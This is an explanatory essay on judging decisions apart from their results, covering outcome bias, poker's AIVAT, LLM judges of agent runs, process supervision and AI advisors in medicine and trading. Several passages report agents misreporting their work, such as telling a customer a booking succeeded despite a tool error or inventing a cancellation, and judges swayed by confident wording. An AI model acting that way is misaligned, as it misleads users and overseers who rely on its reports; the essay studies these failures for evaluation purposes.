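People may also judge decisions differently when they can compare identical ones. Many of Baron and Hershey's students repeated their first rating when they saw the second version of a case, and anyone who notices that only the result has changed has an obvious reason to do so.

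Francesca Gino, one of the study's authors, has had other papers retracted over concerns about their data. Her three co-authors reported to Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, that Sezer and Zhang, not Gino, had collected and analyzed all the data for the five experiments.

The evidence for hiding the result is stronger. Hiding the roll made penalties fairer in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, but most players chose to look at it when they could. Even among the outsiders, who had no stake in the result, 55% chose to look, and 22% were willing to pay to look.

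Letting the person under review decide whether reviewers see the outcome would be no better. When the players under judgment decided whether the outsiders would see the roll, they were nearly 75% more likely to reveal a win than a loss. So someone else has to control the file. Courts in most American states already do something similar, under a rule that keeps jurors from learning whether a plaintiff has been compensated for the loss.

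If a hospital reviews only cases in which the patient died, every reviewer can guess the result even if it is hidden, so the hospital would have to mix in cases that went well. Hiding the result removes a possible clue to something missing from the record, such as a warning sign that the physician ignored. To use that clue without letting it bias the first rating, the reviewer can rate the decision before opening the rest of the file. If the result points to a missing fact, the reviewer can look for evidence that the physician knew it or should have found it, and change the rating only if that evidence exists.

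### Accountability for process or for results

People may also decide differently if they know how others will judge them. Process accountability requires them to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability requires them to answer for how it turned out. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) compared the two in laboratory experiments on probability judgments. Process accountability improved judgment in ways that outcome accountability did not.

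In a much longer study, holding people accountable for results worked better than holding them accountable for process alone. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for the quality of their thinking, the accuracy of their forecasts, both, or neither. All three accountable groups forecast more accurately than the fourth, and the advantage of accuracy accountability over process accountability grew over time.

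The length of the tournament may help explain the difference. Forecasters answered many questions and learned the outcomes, so good and bad luck had time to average out. A surgeon with one unusual case, or a manager who chooses a new factory site once in a career, has too few results for that to happen. Forecasters also state probabilities, so a scoring rule can give partial credit to someone who gave a 40% chance to an event that happened, while a verdict on a single operation usually has no such scale.

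Process accountability, which required forecasters to justify their thinking, had a different benefit in the tournament. It led them to share knowledge more effectively, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Accountability for both process and results led to better accuracy than process accountability alone, and better knowledge sharing than results accountability alone. The gain in shared knowledge is a reason for anyone who writes lessons for others to ask for the reasoning even when results are plentiful.

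The best argument for keeping results in the system is that people can learn to satisfy a process review without deciding any better. A manager who has already decided can fill in all six requirements, adding two alternatives he never seriously considered. Reviewers may also reward visible effort for its own sake. *The input bias* (2003) examines how people misuse information about what went into a piece of work, such as the time it took, when they judge its quality. A 20-page decision record could impress a reviewer in the same way, even if one page held everything that mattered.

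A hospital can use results to detect this kind of box-ticking, but only across many cases. If highly rated decisions lead to no better outcomes than poorly rated ones across hundreds of similar patients, something is probably wrong with the ratings. One death after a highly rated decision doesn't show that. The hospital can use results to check the review form while reviewing each decision without considering its outcome.

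### After-action reviews

Armies, hospitals and companies often hold after-action reviews, or debriefs, in which a group compares what it planned with what happened, discusses the reasons and agrees on what to do next time. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples, totaling 2,136 participants, and found an average improvement of 0.67 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies and found an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations.

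These are large effects, but they mainly concern performance. Neither meta-analysis tested whether people made better decisions given what they knew at the time. A flight crew might do better after a debrief because its members have learned the controls or communicate more clearly, but they might still blame a colleague for a sensible choice that ended badly.

The usual format even encourages that mistake, since everyone knows the result when the discussion begins. This may do little harm in a training exercise, where a wrong step often causes the same problem every time and the result is a good guide to what went wrong. That assumption is less safe for a single failed investment or a patient who died from a known risk. A team could keep the benefits of the discussion and reduce the risk of being misled by the result by starting with a written record of what its members knew and expected.

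### AIVAT: subtracting luck from a poker score

Poker researchers have a way to remove much of the luck from match results. They need it because the cards make those results very noisy. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

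Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, estimate how much each chance event helped or hurt a player and then correct the score for it. In its simplest form, the correction for one event is:

correction = E[u(a)] − u(o)

Here u is an estimate of how many chips a position is worth to the player, o is the actual outcome, and E[u(a)] is the probability-weighted average of u over all possible outcomes. The correction is negative after a lucky card and positive after an unlucky one.

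Their example comes from Leduc hold'em, a small research game played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. The program holds a queen and its opponent a king. Neither bets in the first round, and then a jack turns up as the shared card. The program checks, passing without a bet. The opponent raises, the program calls by matching the bet, and it loses 5 chips.

The estimates for this hand are invented. The program held a queen against a king, and four cards remained: two jacks, a queen and a king. Suppose its position would be worth −2 chips after a jack, +4 after the queen and −4 after the king. Before the card was dealt, the position was worth the average of these, −1 chip, so the jack was 1 chip worse than average. Suppose also that the program's strategy here is to fold half the time, losing 1 chip, and call half the time, losing 5.

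| Event | Average estimate | Estimate after the event | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program gets a queen and the opponent a king | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| A jack turns up | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| The program calls instead of folding | −3 | −5 | +2 |

The adjusted score is −5 + 1 + 1 + 2 = −1. The remaining one-chip loss comes from the opponent's raise, which lowered the program's position from −2 to −3. The method cannot correct for the raise because the opponent's strategy is unknown. The full version of AIVAT also averages over other cards the program might have held while betting the same way.

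The correction for the call removes only the luck in the program's random choice, so a poor strategy still lowers the adjusted score. If the program always called in this situation, the choice would involve no luck, so there would be no correction for it and the adjusted score would be −3. AIVAT evaluates the strategy behind a random choice, while a decision-quality review can examine a particular choice and the reasons for it.

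Burch and colleagues prove that the corrections average out to zero over many hands, however poor the estimates are. Bad estimates remove less of the luck, but they do not favor either player. In a million games of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a program played against itself, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the score from 25.96 chips to 8.10. The number of hands needed for a given level of precision depends on the square of the standard deviation:

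(25.96 / 8.10)² ≈ 10.3

With the adjustment, a match of 80,000 hands could give about as much information as 800,000 hands without it. An older method that corrected only for the cards reduced the standard deviation to 21.29. AIVAT did better mainly because it also used the program's known strategy. AIVAT's advantage depends on how well its estimates fit the players. In Leduc hold'em, it removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players used the strategy behind the estimates, but only 75% when the opponent called and raised at random.

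The adjustment can reverse the apparent result of a match. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) cites an experiment in which the program Pluribus lost chips overall against five human players at a time, yet AIVAT showed that it was playing at a superhuman level.

Kim and Sandholm also used the Pluribus hands to show how an evaluator could abuse AIVAT. The proof that AIVAT is fair assumes that the evaluator chooses the estimates independently of the results. Kim and Sandholm instead adjusted the estimates after seeing the hands, and made all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other estimates, they could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that any given player was winning, or that the same player was losing. They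 advise fixing the estimates before looking at the data. Their extension of AIVAT gives less weight to hands with uncertain estimates. It reduced the number of hands needed by up to another 43% but can introduce some bias.

The same arithmetic works for the nightly export. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a failed run with Ellery gets a correction of +0.842 and a successful one gets −0.158, so both score 0.842. Every run with Zanric scores 0.604. These corrections can be calculated only because the log gives the odds. For a heart operation or a business investment, someone has to estimate the odds, and a reviewer who estimates them after learning the result can bring hindsight bias back into the score.

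## Judging an AI system's decisions apart from their results

An AI agent is easier to review than a physician in one respect, because the software around it can save everything it reads and does. A reviewer doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory of what the agent knew. Someone reviewing the failed export could stop reading the record just before the error message and judge the call to Ellery using only what came before. These records can be very long, so developers often use a language model judge to read them.

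### Stopping the record at each step

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had language models judge customer service and data analysis agents in this way. For each step, the judge received the conversation up to that point, the list of available tools and the step itself, but nothing that came later. It wrote a short critique and recorded whether the step contained an error. If the agent said it would do something next, the judge had to assume it would.

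Three data scientists then checked 1,131 critiques of steps that the judges had marked as errors. They fully agreed with 49%. In another 26%, the judge had found a real error but explained it badly, and in the remaining 25% there was nothing wrong with the step. When the model GPT-OSS-120B reasoned briefly, 41% of its critiques were unjustified, compared with 16% when it reasoned at length. In a rule-learning pipeline, an unjustified critique could produce a rule against a sound decision.

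The data scientists reviewed only the steps that a judge had criticized, so the study does not measure how many errors the judges missed. They also read the whole run, including what happened later, so hindsight could affect how they graded the judges, even though it could not affect the judges themselves.

A related test, *GroundEval* (2026), checks whether an agent can work out what someone else could have known at a given time. One question is whether Morgan could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. The answer depends on which files Morgan had permission to open and when each file appeared. The test scores the answer separately from the evidence behind it, so an agent that gives the right answer after reading a file from March 6 still loses points.

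### Sound moves and useful moves

A judge can also read the whole run and give each decision two ratings. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, did this with REAPER, an agent that learns to play tic-tac-toe. After each game, a model rates whether each move was sound when the agent played it and, separately, whether it helped or hurt the result. A sound move in a lost game therefore goes into memory as a good one. A simpler version of the agent counted every move in a lost game as bad. REAPER also turns its ratings into general rules after every 20 games.

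The agent ran on GPT-5 nano and played against a program that never makes a mistake, so it could at best draw. After 100 practice games, the simpler version drew 81.8% of its games. Adding only the separate ratings brought this to 82.6%, and adding both ratings and rules brought it to 86.8%. Most of the gain came with the rules, but Rada and Lisý did not test rules written without the separate ratings.

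Tic-tac-toe also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is recognizing when a failure involved no mistake, as the reviewer of a failed export must be able to do. A tic-tac-toe player who makes only sound moves cannot lose, so every loss contains a mistake, and REAPER only has to find it.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a judge should see and what it should be asked. The experiment used household tasks in which the order of steps matters, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. Judges saw either the record up to a given action or the whole run without its success label. In runs that went on to succeed, a model called JEV gave the first action an average score of 0.41 for its contribution when it saw only the record up to that point, and 0.59 when it saw the whole run, in which the later steps showed what the action had been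 for.

The wording of the question also affected JEV's scores. When JEV saw the whole run and was asked whether the task would succeed after a given action, it scored actions that completed part of the task at 0.63 and actions that changed nothing at 0.58. An evaluator that knows how the run ended can answer that question without considering the action. When JEV was asked whether the action had helped, it scored the two kinds of action at 0.66 and 0.30, respectively.

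These results favor showing the judge the whole run, but they come from a simulation in which heating a mug always works. On the night of the failed export, calling Ellery did not help, and a judge answering the question correctly would have to say so. The whole run helps a reviewer find out what an action contributed, but judging whether the action was sound requires the record up to the moment it was taken.

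### Faults that leave the result correct

Judges that look only at results can miss many poor decisions. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that AI systems had violated the required procedure in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on a customer service benchmark.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk that handles refunds to find out which faults a judge can detect. The agent must identify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check whether the order qualifies, and then either refund the exact amount or pass the case on. A script produced 100 correct runs, and Mohammadi created 300 faulty runs, each by changing one thing in a correct run. Some of these were lucky successes, in which the agent issued the right refund without checking whether the customer was entitled to it.

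The same 14-billion-parameter model judged all 400 runs in two ways. In one, it read only the customer's request and the final reply. In the other, it read the whole run with instructions to check every step.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Flagged from request and reply | Flagged when checking every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 100 | 33% | 0% |
| Fault absent from the reply, correct result | 125 | 43% | 100% |
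| Fault absent from the reply, wrong result | 75 | 73% | 100% |
| Agent stopped too early | 50 | 100% | 96% |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50 | 50% | 18% |

The 43% and 73% in the reply-only column do not reflect any detected faults. The reply was identical in the faulty and correct versions of each run, and the judge flagged both versions equally often. It tended to flag some kinds of reply, especially those about refunds. A developer who counted only the faulty runs it flagged would have mistaken these flags for detected faults.

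When the judge checked every step, it caught all 200 faults that were absent from the reply. It was much worse at noticing invented promises, such as a claim to have canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. It caught one invented sentence, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In the subscription case, it went through the six steps, found the procedure correct and approved the run.

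Mohammadi later varied separately what the judge was shown and what it was told to check. When the judge was shown every step but told to check only the reply, it caught 69% of the faults that did not appear in the reply. When it was told to check every step but shown only the reply, it could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. So the judge needed to be shown the steps, and it did best when it was also told to check them.

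The judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of an agent's runs contained a fault, nearly half the judge's warnings would be false. The planted faults were also more clear-cut than real ones. When a model handled 60 cases at the same desk, 13 runs broke a rule or ended wrongly, all because the agent stopped too early. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of these 13 runs, along with 4 of the other 47. The judge that read only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the other 47.

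Every correct run in the main experiment also had a correct result, so the experiment covers lucky successes but not sound decisions that ended badly by chance. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example that raises some doubt about whether the judge would have defended such decisions. A judge had to decide whether an agent had correctly moved customer records into a database, and its prompt included a claim that an expert had found a failure. The judge inspected the database and found strong evidence that the transfer had worked, but still accepted the claim.

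### Comparing several attempts

If several agents attempt the same task, a reviewer can see what happened when they made the same choice or a different one. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *AgentLens* to assess agents that repair software. They combined at least five successful runs of each task into a map of approaches that had worked, then scored other runs on how well they matched the map and how sensibly they moved from reading the code to editing and testing it.

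Of 1,136 runs that passed the software tests, 10.7% scored so low that Sahoo and colleagues call them "Lucky Passes". The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. In these runs, an agent might have repeated a failed edit without changing anything important, undone its own progress or skipped testing. The score measures how disorderly a run is, and a disorderly run can still contain a good decision. The map of good practice also depends on results, because only passing runs could contribute to it. A run that passed by luck could therefore help define good practice, and an original but sound approach could receive a low score.

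Execute-Distill-Verify, a method from Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, uses several attempts to decide which lessons to store. It has three stages:

1. Execute. Two agents running on different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. Distill. A third model compares the four runs, along with the task's rules and the responses from its tools, and writes lessons that state when they apply.
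3. Verify. The models behind the first two agents review each lesson separately, using the same evidence. The system stores a lesson only if both approve it.

The method is meant to stop an agent from defending its own mistakes. In one illustration, an agent tries to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the payment fails, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its steps and stores advice to try the certificate again with the steps reordered.

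Human reviewers found that 16% of the lessons from ReasoningBank endorsed an error in this way, compared with 11% of those from its variant that compares several attempts and 5% of those from Execute-Distill-Verify. The paper does not give the number of lessons behind these percentages, so their precision is unknown.

Requiring both reviewers to approve each lesson also excluded some correct ones. Of every 100 lessons proposed, 80 were correct and 20 were incorrect. The system kept about 66 of the correct lessons and 2 of the incorrect ones. With only one reviewer, it would have kept 70 to 72 correct lessons and 6 to 8 incorrect ones.

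Losing 14 correct lessons to keep out 18 bad ones can be worthwhile if the bad ones do enough damage. Zhu and colleagues measured that damage on selected customer service tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson known to be wrong. With the lesson in place, the agent repeated the error in 50% of 60 runs and completed the task in 40%. Removing the lesson cut repeated errors to 30% and raised completion to 55%, while correcting it cut errors to 20% and raised completion to 65%. On tasks not used to write the lessons, agents completed 85.1% with Execute-Distill-Verify, 81.1% with the ReasoningBank variant and 76.4% without memory.

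As with ReasoningBank's variant, comparing runs can reveal a chance failure only if several runs make the same choice. If all four runs of the nightly export call Ellery and one fails, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the other three succeeds. But if two runs call Ellery and fail while two call Zanric and succeed, the comparison favors the worse tool. The reviewers would not catch this mistake, because they only reread the existing runs without testing the lesson.

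The fall from 11% to 5% also doesn't measure outcome bias, because Zhu and colleagues count a lesson only if it endorses an error the agent made during the run. They would not count "Use Zanric for the nightly export", because calling Ellery was not an error and the mistake first appears in the lesson.

### Process and outcome supervision in training

Researchers who train language models faced a similar choice before it was common for agents to write lessons. They could use outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer, or process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. Unlike a stored lesson, this feedback changes the model's parameters.

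Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A model trained on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. But among the problems each model answered correctly, the reasoning contained a mistake in 19.8% of cases for the first model and 11.4% for the second. The ratings of the reasoning were noisy, but they suggest that the model rewarded only for its answers was more often right by luck.

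The researchers also trained reward models, which score a solution so that another model can learn from the score. Even when a reward model had learned only from final answers, its scores agreed more with people's judgments of the steps than with whether the answers were right. Using such a model's scores for training reduced the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%, close to the 3.8% they achieved with feedback on each step.

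In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. They collected 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps and used them to train a reward model to pick the best of many solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of competition-style problems. On a separate set of 234 science and mathematics questions, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

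The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the feedback differed. Process supervision again performed best, and checking only the final answer performed worst. They attribute the latter result partly to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

Mathematics is a favorable case for process supervision because a solution with no mistakes always reaches the right answer, although a flawed one can also reach it by luck. Results from mathematics therefore cannot show how well process or outcome feedback avoids penalizing a sound decision that turns out badly by chance.

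More recent work combines the two. The method in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) removes runs from training when the quality of the reasoning doesn't match the result. In the export example, this would discard both chance failures and lucky successes, if the reasoning was rated accurately.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to check the steps of a solution without the expense of labeling them. The model checks each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The researchers reward only the prediction, but careful checking leads to better predictions, so this reward also trains the model to check the steps. A model with 4 billion parameters performed well at finding errors after training on only 3,200 solutions.

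This would work less well where results depend on luck. Both export tools succeed more than half the time, so a model rewarded for correct predictions should predict success whichever tool the agent calls. It would not be rewarded for marking a call to Zanric as a mistake.

Liu and colleagues tested giving agents feedback on each step. A small model trained only on results completed 72.8% of the household tasks. It completed 82.9% when JEV also scored how much each action had helped, but only 69.3% when JEV instead scored whether the task would succeed. Feedback on each step can thus be worse than none if it measures the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, also describes it as harder to collect than feedback on results and easier for a model to exploit if the scoring is badly designed. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that it can encourage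 needlessly long reasoning.

### Why reviewers still need results

A judge that never learns the results can mistake a good account of a decision for a good decision. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that confident wording misled judges whether or not the agent had succeeded.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used known results to make a judge less likely to over-credit agents. They showed a model past runs that the judge had assessed wrongly, along with their actual results, and had it rewrite the judging criteria. The judge then applied the new criteria to other runs without seeing their results. A hospital can use past results to check its review form in the same way.

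The judge passed 9 of 52 failed customer service runs with general criteria and 6 with the rewritten criteria. In one of the three runs that accounted for the difference, the booking tool had returned an error because the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the reservation was complete. The rewritten criteria included checking for such errors.

The judge's overall agreement with the true results rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, but a difference of three runs could be due to chance and is too small to establish how much the criteria help. With either set of criteria, the judge recognized only 2 of the 10 successful runs. It was also a small model, with 7 billion parameters.

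Hiding the result can do harm if it also hides other evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a model revise its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge could not see the instructions the answers had to follow, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without feedback raised it to 87%. A judge reviewing the export agent likewise needs the log of past runs and the agent's instructions, even if it doesn't see whether the export arrived.

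The agent's reasons may be harder to obtain. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The record of the export would still show whether the agent opened the log before it called Ellery, but a reviewer might have to infer whether the success rates influenced the choice.

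## Building rules for AI advisors in medicine and investment

A rule for an AI advisor can be wrong even when it is based on thousands of accurate records, enough for luck to average out. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known example, from 1990s research on predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers wanted to help doctors admit high-risk patients to the hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned rules that people could read, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

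Patients with asthma really had died less often than other patients, because doctors considered them especially at risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The extra treatment there more than offset the added risk. An advisor that followed the rule would have sent them home without that treatment. This is confounding, in which a comparison mixes up the effects of two things, here the asthma and the extra care that came with it.

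Suppose that, with ordinary care, pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 15% of those with it, and that intensive care lowers the death rate for patients with asthma to 5%. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, the records will show a death rate of 5% with asthma and 10% without it. A million more records from the same hospital would only make those two figures more precise, and testing the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death on new patients there would seem to confirm it. Adding a column for the type of care would not help, because no asthma patient in the records would have received ordinary care. The missing information has to come from medical knowledge or from hospitals that treat such patients differently, since nobody could ethically withhold intensive care to find out.

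The researchers caught the mistake because they could read the rule. They decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients, since it might have learned the same pattern, and others like it, without anyone noticing. Written lessons have the same advantage if a doctor checks them.

### Agent Hospital and its successors

Later medical systems learn rules from simulated patients. In *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024), language models play the patients, nurses and doctors. The simulator picks a disease, then generates a patient with a suitable history, symptoms and test results. A doctor agent has to choose the right examinations and name the disease. If it succeeds, it stores the case as an example. If it fails, it compares its answer with the correct one and writes a principle for avoiding the mistake.

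The system then tests the principle and discards it if it leads to a wrong diagnosis. The main text describes a test on the same patient, and the appendix describes one on other cases drawn from medical documents. The difference matters because a doctor agent can reason well and still be wrong. If a set of symptoms points to one disease 80% of the time and to a rarer one otherwise, diagnosing the more common disease is sound but wrong for one patient in five. A principle that favors the rarer disease would pass a test on that patient but lead to the wrong diagnosis for about four in five later patients with the same symptoms.

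After treating 20,000 simulated patients in each of 21 departments, the agents diagnosed 95.3% of new simulated patients correctly, up from 77.0%. On MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, the gain with GPT-4o was smaller, from 88.2% to 92.2%. In cardiology, accuracy dropped markedly between the 12,000th and 14,000th patients, and Li and colleagues suggest that unhelpful lessons may have caused the drop.

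Developers have continued to work with simulated patients. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists MedAgentSim, which combines doctor, patient and tool agents, and *MedEvoEval* (2026) evaluates doctor agents that keep learning from simulated cases. In *OpenHospital* (2026), diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.1% to 57.3% over 22 batches of training, while agreement with the correct treatment plan rose only from 58.5% to 61.5%. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) points out that success on simulated patients does not establish that a system works in a clinic. A simulator also reveals the correct diagnosis every time, whereas a real doctor may learn only whether the patient got better.

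### Turning gains and losses into beliefs

An investment advisor gets a clear result every day, but much of it is luck. *FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trading system modeled on an investment firm. Analyst agents summarize news, company reports and prices, and a manager agent decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The manager writes a reflection after any losing day. Since share prices fall on nearly half of all trading days, many sound decisions will trigger a reflection.

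FinCon also learns by trading the same nine months of 2022 four times. After each pass, a model compares the results with those of the previous pass, explains why one pass was more profitable and turns the explanation into investment beliefs. For Alphabet's shares, the final beliefs included putting immediate market signals ahead of strong quarterly results, with a warning that this could mean selling too early in a stable or rising market.

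Comparing two passes over the same months removes some luck, because the prices are the same in both. But the beliefs may suit only those months, and 2022 was a bad year for American shares. Over the following eight months, FinCon earned 25.1% on Alphabet with its beliefs and lost 11.9% without them, while holding the shares earned 22.4%. On a portfolio of three stocks, it earned 113.8% with beliefs and 28.4% without. These large differences come from a single stretch of market history, and FinCon ran on GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data covered at least part of that stretch.

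Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a framework called FINSABER to test whether such results last. Most earlier studies covered less than a year and fewer than ten stocks, often famous ones such as Tesla and Amazon. Testing on companies that are famous because they did well biases the results upward. FINSABER covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later disappeared from the stock market.

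FinMem's developers had reported that the system returned 61.8% on Tesla over six months. In the retest of the same months, FinMem earned 19.9% with one model and 5.3% with another. On randomly selected stocks over the longer period, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for a system called FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. Both systems also did worse than buying and holding relative to the risk they took. The language model strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The retest used only FinCon's method of selecting stocks, so it did not test FinCon's written beliefs.

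Live trading prevents a model from knowing the future, and *LiveTradeBench* (2025) argues that it is the most faithful test. It is also slow. *When Agents Trade* (2025) covered two months of live trading when it was published. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, notes that the LiveTradeBench test lasted 50 days and that new models cannot be tested live on those same days.

Wang replayed three periods of the American market, showing agents each headline only after its publication time. Six small and mid-size models completed 91 runs. None had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the market and broad investment styles would have earned. Runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

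Alpha estimated from a full year of trading had a standard error of about 7.2 points. At the same volatility, 50 trading days would give a standard error of about 16 points, so an agent would need an annual alpha of about 32 points to be distinguishable from luck. Detecting an alpha of 3 points a year would take about 23 years of trading. A lesson drawn from one profitable month therefore has almost no statistical support.

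Yet the agents reliably followed the rules they were given, and an advisor that does this will follow bad rules too. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, it cut its share in stocks in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 points.

### One failed treatment in seven steps

This example, with invented figures, shows how an advisor could learn from a failure without overreacting. A clinic uses an AI advisor to recommend antibiotics for simple bladder infections. In an earlier trial, drug A cured 450 of 500 patients and drug B cured 400 of 500. The trial assigned the drugs at random, so the comparison does not have the asthma problem. The advisor recommends drug A for a 34-year-old woman, and a week later she is still ill.

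| Step | Error it prevents | Tested in AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the forecast, reasons and alternatives beforehand | Changing the original view to fit the result | In part; mostly inferred from work on people |
| 2. Judge the decision before revealing the result | Outcome bias | In part; the effect on bias is inferred from work on people |
| 3. Allow "no change" as a lesson | Inventing a fault | Yes |
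| 4. Pool similar cases | Learning from a single piece of luck | In part; mostly inferred from statistics |
| 5. Test the rule on fresh paired cases | False acceptance | Yes |
| 6. Attach a scope, an evidence count and a review date | Using a rule too widely or for too long | Scope only |
| 7. Keep trying the rejected option where that is safe | The hot stove effect | No; inferred from theory and work on people |

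Nobody appears to have tested all seven steps together.

Before the woman takes the drug, the advisor records her symptoms and that she has not recently taken antibiotics, along with its forecast of a 90% chance of a cure. It also records why it preferred drug A to drug B or to waiting for a laboratory test. This record prevents the error Fischhoff's volunteers made when they misremembered their own estimates. Models can make useful forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) matched expert human forecasters on a standard set of questions. But single forecasts were unstable, so the system had to combine several, which takes more computation.

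The record needs exact times as well as dates. Wang tested a simple rule for trading on company news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date, but many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed. With the correct times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

A saved forecast can also do harm if the advisor reads it before reassessing the patient. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had a model repeatedly estimate whether intensive care patients would soon need a ventilator. Showing the model its previous assessment made the new estimate less accurate in 46.2% of cases and more accurate in 30.3%. Changing the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points, with the same medical evidence. The main model was small and predicted little better than chance, but average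 errors also grew in the other seven models tested. The clinic should therefore show the old forecast to the reviewer but not to the advisor.

The reviewer then reads the record without learning whether the drug worked. The decision was sound because the advisor used the best available figures and considered the alternatives. After judging the decision, the reviewer learns that the treatment failed and checks whether the record lacked a relevant fact, such as a recent course of drug A from another clinic. In this case, it did not. Hiding the result helped people in the dice game, but experiments have not established that it reduces outcome bias in AI judges. The step requires an extra review, and an AI reviewer may criticize sound decisions for other reasons.

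The lesson writer can now record "no change". Drug A has cured 450 of 501 patients (89.8%), which is still well ahead of drug B. Nakayashiki's neutral instruction also gave the writer the option of "no change", which led to fewer bad choices.

AI advisors may need a "no change" option when they make recommendations as well as when they draw lessons from results. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o advised on which of 800 university students needed help. Eight weeks into the course, it recommended action for 73% of them, compared with 30% in the benchmark. The benchmark used the students' final results, so some of the extra recommendations may have been reasonable at the time. Atkinson was also presenting a competing product. Adding a prompt against unnecessary action made GPT-4o recommend action too rarely, so an advisor that can choose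 "no change" may choose it too often.

One failure is weak evidence, but many similar cases can reveal a pattern. Suppose the clinic reviews the 500 patients who took drug A in the trial and finds that 30 of them had also taken it in the previous three months. Of these, 12 were not cured (40%), compared with 38 of the other 470 (8%). This suggests a rule to give drug B to anyone who has recently taken drug A. The woman's failed treatment does not support the rule, because she had not recently taken drug A.

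Pooling takes time and can introduce new errors. If the clinic divides its patients in enough ways, some group will do badly by chance. Patients who recently took drug A may also have infections that would resist drug B. In that case, the proposed rule would repeat the asthma mistake.

A fresh test can check for both problems. The clinic first runs the advisor with and without the rule on the same new patient files and compares the cases where the advice differs. This takes little effort and would show, for example, if the advisor was applying the rule to anyone who had ever taken an antibiotic. To learn whether patients do better with the rule, doctors then have to assign the two drugs at random among patients who recently took drug A, provided the doctors consider both drugs acceptable and the patients agree.

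If the true cure rates in this group are 60% for drug A and 80% for drug B, the formula given earlier requires about 81 patients on each drug. A clinic that treats 500 bladder infections a year would see only about 30 eligible patients, so the test would take more than five years. Ten such clinics together could finish it in just over six months. Tests such as PACE have reduced false acceptances in AI systems but have also rejected many real improvements.

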